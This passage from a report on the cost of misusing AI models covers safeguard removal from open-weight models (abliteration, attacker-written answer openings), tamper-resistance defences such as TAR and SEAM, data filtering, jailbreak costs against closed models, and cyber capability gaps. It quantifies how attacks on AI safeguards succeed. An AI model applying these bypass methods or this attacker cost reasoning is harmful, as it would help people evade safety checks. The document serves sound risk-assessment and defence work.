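FAR.AI found a similar gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's newest large model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests. When the testers wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, the figure rose to as much as 99.4%. An assessor who had only made direct requests would have rated both models as very safe.

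For some requests, getting past the safeguards costs nothing because they already allow the model to help. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop working cyberattacks over many steps.

### Why the first remover's cost hardly matters

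Once somebody shares an altered model, nobody else has to repeat the work. If everyone who uses the copy counts as sharing its cost, each person's total is:

cost per user = cost of removal / number of users + that user's running costs

Suppose a specialist spends $5,000 on labour and computing to remove the safeguards from a difficult model, and 1,000 people use the result. The average cost is $5 per user, but the specialist pays the full $5,000.

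Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. That is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, so the specialist's $5,000 would work out to about $1.35 per download. There were certainly fewer users than downloads, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times. Even if only one download in a hundred represented a separate user, the cost would be about $135 per user.

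Volkov notes that an attacker can distribute the change as an add-on of less than 100 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can attach it, so the attacker doesn't need to share the whole model.

Making safeguards more expensive to remove helps mainly if it deters everyone who would share the modified model. If removal cost $500,000 instead of $5,000, most people would give up, but a single government or wealthy enthusiast could still pay for it and publish the result. Defences against removal therefore have to be judged by whether they would stop such well-funded actors, rather than the average user.

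Estimates of how many altered models are available vary with the method of counting. WXXI News reports more than 6,000 on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, but doesn't say who counted them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, combining three labels that uploaders use. CBS News found more than 8,000 with a single search term. These figures can't be compared to show growth from month to month, and they exclude copies that people keep privately or share elsewhere. The tenfold rise since 2024 is more informative, provided that WXXI's two figures used the same method.

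The total number of altered versions matters less to an assessor than whether someone has altered the model an attacker would want. Six thousand altered versions of small, old models could be less dangerous than one good altered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why a later fix doesn't reach existing copies

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed an altered model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Removal stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have copies keep them and can upload them elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available if platforms start taking altered models down.

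Developers have the same problem with their original releases. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. FAR.AI published its attack results five days later. Moonshot can change its own service and train its next model differently, but anyone who downloaded the weights in those five days still has a model that responds to the same text.

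A developer could publish a corrected version of the model and ask people to switch, and businesses with a reputation to protect might do so. An attacker has no reason to switch unless the new version is also much more capable.

### Paying for the hardware

A small altered model runs on an ordinary computer, but the largest open-weight models do not. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter is compressed to half a byte, which is common, either model's weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes.

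Companies that sell computing power have estimated what this costs for Kimi K3. The cloud company DigitalOcean estimates that the cheapest suitable single server, reserved around the clock, costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, says that buying servers for a compressed version costs roughly $740,000, before power, cooling, networking and an engineer's time. It puts the median price of renting an Nvidia H200 chip on demand at $4.29 an hour, so the 16 chips that the compressed version needs would cost about $69 an hour.

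| Way of running a model the size of Kimi K3 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Renting 16 chips on demand for a 40-hour project | $2,750 |
| Reserving one suitable server for a month | $27,800 |
| Buying two servers with 16 chips | $740,000, plus running costs |

At those rental prices, an attacker would have to use the 16 chips continuously for about 15 months before buying them became cheaper, so renting makes more sense for a single project. The cloud company could close the attacker's account, but a company that only rents out machines doesn't normally process the prompts itself, so it is less likely to notice misuse than a company that hosts the model.

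DigitalOcean and Featherless both sell hosted access to models, so they benefit if running one privately looks expensive. Northflank, another cloud company, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production use. This advice is for companies serving many customers, and one attacker could run the model on far fewer. Moonshot hasn't published a minimum.

An attacker could save money by compressing the model further. Featherless says that a more heavily compressed Kimi K3 would fit on one eight-chip server, which typically costs around $370,000, but that published test results would no longer be a good guide to its abilities.

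Many attackers won't need a model this large. Volkov compares three models that all scored about 68 on a broad test of knowledge, although the oldest had 65 billion parameters and the smallest had 3.8 billion. A given level of ability therefore tends to require less hardware as developers release better small models. An assessor should price the smallest altered model that can do the attacker's task.

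### Skill, and paying someone else to run the model

Running a huge model also takes more skill than running a free removal tool. DigitalOcean says hosting Kimi K3 requires a specific recent version of the serving software, with code written specially for the model. Someone also has to spread the weights across several chips and keep the system working. Altering a model of this size may be harder too, though *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports experiments in removing refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

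An attacker can avoid the hardware and technical work by paying a host that runs an altered model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells browser access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The article says the service is meant for cybersecurity work that other models refuse, such as simulating attacks. The company was working on ways to prevent violent uses but hadn't introduced robust identity checks.

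Using such a service takes no more skill than using an ordinary chatbot. But the host could keep records and hand them to the police, so attackers who want privacy still need the skill to run the model themselves and the money for hardware.

### Whether an altered model still works well

Removing refusals can make a model less capable, but the loss is often small. Volkov found minimal loss on exam-style multiple-choice questions. The harmful answers looked reasonable at a glance, but Volkov did not measure their quality.

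To limit damage to the model, removal tools check how much an edit changes the first word or word fragment of its answers to harmless requests. In Young's experiments, a small change by this measure didn't guarantee a small loss of ability. Earlier comparisons also found large differences between tools, so a good result with one doesn't show that another will do as little damage.

An altered model can also become much more willing to help without becoming much more useful. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 46% to 50%. In another, altered coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their success rate depended on their size. An assessor should therefore test an altered model on something close to the attacker's intended task, and compare it with the original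 on a harmless version of that task.

A moderate loss of quality raises the attacker's cost only modestly. Suppose the original model completes a task in 50% of attempts and the altered one in 40%. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 2.5 attempts instead of 2, or 25% more computing time. With the 16 rented chips, a project that would have cost $2,750 would cost about $3,440. This estimate assumes the attacker can tell which attempts succeeded, which is easy for code that either runs or doesn't, but much harder for instructions that someone would have to test in a laboratory.

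## Checking whether an open-weight model resists safeguard removal

An attacker can strip ordinary refusal training from an open-weight model in minutes, so researchers have looked for safeguards that last longer. Some make the refusals harder to remove. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker gains little by removing the refusals. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal expensive. The developer can measure that cost before releasing the weights.

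### Training a model to resist tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal signals. In 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues published a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated tampering. The training software fine-tunes the model for several steps on harmful answers, then measures how harmful the attacked version is. It adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version would still favour refusals, and repeats this many times. Another part of the training keeps the model's harmless answers close to what they were before.

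SEAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced the same year, is meant to leave a model bad at everything if someone fine-tunes it to give harmful answers. Each step of fine-tuning shifts the weights in a direction that improves the model's performance on the training examples. The method is designed to make the direction that improves harmful answers the opposite of the one that improves harmless answers. It does this by lowering the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

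Papers on defences against safeguard removal often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. One step can use several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but several hundred steps is still very little work for an attacker.

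TAR and SEAM also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two attacks that involve no training: editing the refusal pattern out of the weights (abliteration) and writing the opening of the model's answer. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to a set of requests called BeaverTails:

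| Version of the model | No attack | Attacker writes the opening | Attacker edits out the refusal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

On two other sets of requests, editing succeeded against the SEAM model 96% and 93% of the time. TAR held up better, but it is hard to say by how much because the paper gives two different results for it on each set, 62% and 68% on one, and 33% and 77% on the other. In a further experiment with a different model as the judge, editing succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% in the table.

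The table also counts a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it. Most attackers would rather have one copy that works, so Kuo and colleagues also tested a single edit chosen using other requests. It succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. TAR may therefore make an attacker search longer for a good edit.

TAR also makes the model less capable for all users. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the TAR model scored 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for the SEAM model and 68.0% for the undefended one. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much capability, and an attacker could use a better one.

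Kuo and colleagues then added simulated editing attacks to the training. TAR with this addition was the strongest combination overall, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests, compared with about 77% for the undefended model, and editing succeeded on 67%, compared with about 99%. The fine-tuning attack was also mild, because only a tenth of its examples were harmful.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran a broader test of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences built in. They tried many settings for each attack and counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18% on the general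 test, compared with 45% without it.

Some defences did work against a much weaker attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for that attack, cut the harmfulness score of a small Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records and overlooks a few harmful ones. But an attacker can use as much harmful data as they like, and the score was at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack for every tested version of Booster and TAR tuned for the weaker one.

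Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two larger ones the team tried were about as easy to alter, and Llama 3 70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and SEAM leave the model's dangerous knowledge largely in place. Unlearning methods try to delete it after training. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, these methods tend to hide the knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading ones.

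With filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from the data before training the model, so the model learns little about the dangerous subject. Someone who later removes its refusals still has to train it on that subject.

The best evidence for filtering comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A modern language model's training data contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the filter combines simple rules with trained classifiers. The team trained one classifier on expert-labelled documents to help it discard less harmless biology text.

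Casper and colleagues report that this filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but discarded many harmless documents. The filtered models contained significantly less knowledge of the subject and withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best defences that developers add after training. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so this is not an independent assessment. The experiments also used stand-in knowledge related to biological threats, which is safer to study than real weapons instructions but may not behave quite the same way.

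Other results are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which one version of filtering did not work for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to be more durable than filtering out a niche topic.

Filtering may also work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering lowered performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many.

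Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. Evo 2's data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. The study of protein models also measures how much computing power it takes to restore the lost ability through fine-tuning. The same measurement would be useful for language models, and an assessor can convert it directly into a price.

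### Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking

Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter out of training data than instructions for making a virus more dangerous. Those instructions have few everyday uses, so a developer can discard them without making the model much less useful, but hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. To fix a security flaw, a model has to find it and understand what an intruder could do with it, which is also much of the work of attacking it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

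*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot AI scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security-related material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For the open-weight release, the company removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

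Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
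|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, with filtering | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so the new training added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

These scores allow a rough estimate of how much the filtering slows an attacker. If all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent, the unfiltered model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts and the filtered one on about 43%. An attacker would then need about 2.4 attempts on average instead of 1.8, or roughly 28% more computing time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some may take no extra attempts, and the filtered model may no longer be able to do others.

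An attacker could also avoid that cost by using DeepSeek's model, which scored within five points of the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot withheld, on Moonshot's test.

The Indian Express reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but the company doesn't claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. According to Maier, Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is weak reassurance, because those closed models have classifiers and account enforcement, while FAR.AI needed only a few lines of text to get past K3.1 Pro's refusals.

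### How filtered knowledge can return

An attacker can restore what a filter left out by training the model on it. For hacking, that material is easy to find because security researchers routinely publish software flaws and how to exploit them. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably keeps whatever K3 had learned about security and would need less retraining. Maier's account mentions no test of how much retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points.

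In biology, the attacker would first have to collect suitable texts. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is, but that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The attacker can also put documents in the model's prompt instead of training it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats well when they supplied the relevant information, such as could be found in a textbook or scientific paper. Some unlearning methods prevented this, but only until someone tampered with the model.

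A model with a search tool might find such papers by itself. It might also search badly, as people do outside their own field, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering should still make the work harder for a novice who doesn't know which documents matter, but it offers much less protection against a biologist who already has them.

### Attacking the model before release

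To find out how well a model's safeguards hold up, the developer has to attack them and compare the model before and afterwards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, provide free software for this. It removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning or editing. It then measures accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model gets right, and compliance, the rate at which it answers dangerous requests. Multiplying the two gives the model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and the safety gap is the amount by which this product rises:

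safety gap = (accuracy × compliance after removal) − (accuracy × compliance before removal)

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 10% of dangerous requests. After its safeguards are removed, it gets 68% right and complies with 95%. The product of the two rates rises from 0.07 to about 0.65, so the safety gap is about 0.58.

If filtering had limited the model's accuracy to 35%, the product after removal would be only about 0.33. Even that figure overstates what the model knows if each question has four options, because random guessing would get 25% right and give a product of 0.24.

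The product after removal is a better guide to risk than the gap, because a model that never refused anything would have a gap of about zero without being any safer. In the Llama 3 family, both numbers grew with model size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models knew more about hazardous biology, and fine-tuning on 51 examples removed their refusals.

The toolkit includes only two kinds of attack and small sets of questions, so a careful developer would test more widely. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the most effective attack was the strongest against only 14 of the 21 models. The developer should also try many settings and discard results from attacks that ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues kept such results, one attack made a Qwen model look very harmful but cut its score on the general test from 59% to 18%. For a filtered model, the tests should include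 retraining it on the missing subject and giving it relevant documents.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of o3, one of the company's closed models at the time. This kind of worst-case fine-tuning accounts for the loss of refusals and also estimates what a well-funded attacker could teach the model.

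Casper and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers models from 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Moonshot's 2026 comparison for K3.1 Pro shows what the company's own filtering achieved, but not what an attacker could get by fine-tuning the released model. Anyone assessing another 2026 model should check its technical report for a worst-case test, and treat the attacker's best result as unknown if there isn't one.

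Developers need time for these tests. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights. A developer could use a similar period to let outside testers fine-tune the model on its servers, and delay releasing the weights if the results were bad.

### What a developer can claim about the attacker's cost

A successful test attack shows that removing the safeguards costs no more than the testers spent. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because someone else may know a cheaper method. The developer can fairly claim, for example, that its testers spent $1,000 on these attacks and could not raise the model's biology score above a given level, but not that removal costs at least $1,000.

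For models that rely on refusals, current evidence supports only a very low estimate of the cost of removing safeguards, even with defences like TAR or SEAM. If 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost $50, a new defence that makes the attacker train ten times as long would add $450. Only the first attacker would have to pay this if they shared the altered model.

A developer that filters information about biological threats out of its training data can make a stronger claim that its model resists safeguard removal, provided its tests included retraining the model and giving it relevant documents. An attacker then has to know what information is missing, find it and check that the model has learned it correctly. This mostly takes expertise and time, so the developer should report how many hours its specialists needed as well as what they spent on computing.

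Moonshot's results support only a modest claim about hacking. By the rough estimate above, its filtering raises an attacker's computing bill by about a quarter. An attacker willing to use DeepSeek's model instead would pay nothing extra.

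## Comparing the total cost of misuse under each kind of release

Defences against safeguard removal add little to what an attacker spends on an open-weight model, so most of that bill is for computing. With a closed model, most of it may be for finding jailbreaks, because the attacker may have to search again after each patch. An assessor can compare the two by adding up the spending over a whole project:

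closed total = cost of finding a jailbreak × (days needed / days a jailbreak lasts) + accounts lost + usage fees

open-weight total = one-time removal + computing

### A 90-day example

Suppose an attacker wants a model's help for 90 days. The numbers in this example are invented, but the two costs of finding a jailbreak are close to FAR.AI's estimates for weakly and strongly defended models.

For a weakly defended closed model, each search costs $300 and each jailbreak lasts 10 days. The attacker needs nine searches, which cost $2,700. Replacing banned accounts costs another $600 and usage fees come to $1,000, for a total of $4,300. If each search costs $14,200 instead, the nine searches cost $127,800 and the total is $129,400.

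For an open-weight model, the attacker downloads a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed, so removing them costs the attacker nothing. The attacker then rents a server for $20 an hour. Over 90 days, this costs $3,600 at two hours a day, or $43,200 if the server runs day and night.

The $20 is realistic for a large model, though not for the very largest. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes and fit on four Nvidia H200 chips. Renting all four costs about $17 an hour at the median price Featherless gives.

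The example assumes that every patch forces a full new search, that the attacker needs a working jailbreak the whole time, and that both models do the job equally well. It also treats the attacker's time as free. Spending 40 hours setting up the server, at $50 an hour, would add $2,000 to the open-weight total, raising it above $4,300. FAR.AI's search prices already consist of query fees, so the $1,000 should cover only the queries sent after each search succeeds.

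Changing one or two of these numbers often reverses the ranking:

| Change to the example | Closed | Open-weight | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: $300 a search, server used two hours a day | $4,300 | $3,600 | Open-weight |
| Each jailbreak lasts 30 days | $2,500 | $3,600 | Closed |
| After the first search, a $30 repair gets past each patch | $2,140 | $3,600 | Closed |
| The server is always on | $4,300 | $43,200 | Closed |
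| The attacker rents 16 chips for a model the size of Kimi K3, at $69 an hour | $4,300 | $12,420 | Closed |
| Each search costs $14,200 | $129,400 | $3,600 | Open-weight |
| Each search costs $14,200 and the server is always on | $129,400 | $43,200 | Open-weight |
| As above, but one jailbreak lasts all 90 days | $15,800 | $43,200 | Closed |

Misusing an open-weight model costs about as much as misusing a weakly defended closed model. The closed model becomes cheaper if a jailbreak lasts longer than 13.5 days, or if the attacker runs the server for more than about 2.4 hours a day. Few assessors could estimate either number that precisely, so a difference of $700 is weak evidence that one is cheaper than the other.

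Strong safeguards make the ranking much harder to reverse. At $14,200 a search, even an always-on server costs only a third as much as the closed model. But each search may cost far less if an expert adapts the attack. At a hypothetical $1,800 for six hours of expert work, nine searches would cost $16,200, bringing the closed model's total to $17,800. That is about five times the cost of the part-time server, but well below the cost of the always-on server.

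### Where fine-tuning services fit

As FAR.AI showed in 2025, attackers can also remove a closed model's refusals through a developer's fine-tuning service, paying for a training run instead of a search. Suppose a run costs $50 and the developer shuts down each altered model after 30 days. Over 90 days, the attacker would need three runs, which cost $150. With the same accounts and usage fees, the total is $1,750, less than any other route in the table. A fine-tuning service can therefore be as cheap to misuse as an open-weight model, but only while the developer doesn't notice the altered models. If the developer caught each one within a day, the attacker would need 90 runs and probably 90 accounts.

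FAR.AI's results are now mainly of historical interest because the companies have since replaced the models it attacked. The results don't establish that the same attack works on the services companies sell today. An assessor should check which current models customers can fine-tune and which defences cover the fine-tuned copies. If a developer offers fine-tuning only for its older or smaller models, an attacker who uses it gets only those models' capabilities.

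### Adjusting the price for what the model can do

A cheap model is a poor bargain if it keeps failing. When the attacker can tell which attempts have worked, the useful figure is the cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. If each attempt cost $50 with any of these models, a success would cost $500 with K3 and about $70 to $85 with the closed models. An attacker using a closed model would therefore save more than $400 on a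 single network, enough to pay for a $300 jailbreak.

K3 did worse on a harder test, in which the institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 never achieved it, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results suggest that an attacker who needs arbitrary code execution can't make up the difference with more cheap attempts, and has to find a better model or supply the missing skill.

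On other tasks, the open-weight model is cheaper even after the adjustment. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED article, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. A DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could run DeepSeek at least five times for the price of one OpenAI run. OpenAI's model had a larger lead in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company to reach another. It completed 27 of 31 objectives, and DeepSeek completed 21.

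Open-weight models also had lower usage fees in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the prices developers charge on their own services, where the host can keep records and close accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to pay for a private server.

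The newest closed models can do things that no model could do a few months ago. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

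Real networks may be harder to attack than this one, which nobody was monitoring for intruders and where a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The $168 also excludes what an outsider would have to spend to get past the safeguards. But the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors illustrates what an attacker may give up by using a model that is several months behind.

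Better tools can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk depends increasingly on the whole system of the model, its tools and the software that directs it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and has an interest in the threat looking serious, but AISI also expects that better supporting software or a human guide would improve its results. An assessor should therefore test a weaker model with good tools before deciding that it can't do the job.

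### How many months open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the capability gap in months. They take the score of the best open-weight model and look up when a closed model first reached the same score.

| Who estimated it | Subject | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025, from outside data | Overall | Leading models in 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
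| Epoch AI | Overall | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | Cyber | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's two figures come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which matches the model to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for hacking.

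AISI concluded that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also considers its result on long attacks weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

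Individual tests of GLM-5.3 give both smaller and larger gaps. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests on the V8 flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and objects to the release of such models, so it gains if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous.

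The security company Irregular found a longer delay between closed and open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier.

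Such scores may partly reflect memorized code. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized during training. A model can use the memorized original to identify what has changed, but it can't do this with private software that wasn't in its training data. Irregular had observed the same behavior in closed models, so it may not bias the gap between open and closed models much, but it could make both look better at finding flaws than they are.

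There is no figure in months for how far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models. The joint UK–US assessment placed it above GLM-5.2 and significantly below the best closed models. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best closed models. CAISI's estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark and is less certain than its estimates for other models. AISI planned to measure K3's gap in the same way as GLM-5.2's, but its blog listed no result by 25 November.

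The evidence is much thinner in biology. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's tests of general science also suggest a small gap. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad-level problems, while three leading closed models scored between 79% and 83%. But these problems test scientific reasoning, not the practical knowledge someone would need to make a weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results, so the gap of four to seven months in cyber may not apply to biology.

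### The gap for an attacker who faces safeguards

Researchers measure the capability gap between closed and open-weight models with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. Outsiders face those safeguards, so they may get less from a closed model than from a weaker open-weight one.

In SaferAI's test, for example, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work has both harmless and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. For someone who can't get past those refusals, GLM-5.2 is the more capable hacking tool, even though the underlying model is months behind.

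In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI set it to work building exploits step by step without saying that the purpose was malicious. SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to the second kind, which could explain why its results seem to contradict CAISI's first result. The second result is a better guide to the cost of misuse, because an attacker can leave out the malicious purpose.

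GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, so the results are a lower bound on what an altered copy would answer. Anthropic made such a copy of GLM-5.3, which refused less and still did most ordinary tasks normally.

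### Why attackers look for the weakest adequate model

The sensible choice for an attacker is whichever model can do the job at the lowest total cost, and that may be a closed model with poor safeguards. At FAR.AI's price of $206 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, the nine searches in the 90-day example cost $1,854, and the total is about $3,450. This is slightly less than the $3,600 for the open-weight server, and the attacker doesn't have to learn how to run one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $581 a search, the total is about $6,830.

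These totals may not hold for newer versions of either model. They show that keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make misuse expensive, and that strong safeguards on one closed model protect only the abilities that attackers can't get from a model that is easier to misuse. If misusing Claude Fable 5 costs $129,400 and misusing an adequate alternative costs $3,600, an attacker needs to spend only $3,600.

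As cheaper models improve, more of them become adequate for attackers. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper, more efficient models, while the most advanced ones get the headlines. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, on a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. Given public information about that flaw and another known one, the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A model like this may already be adequate for attacking targets that haven't installed the latest updates.

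### What real offenders use

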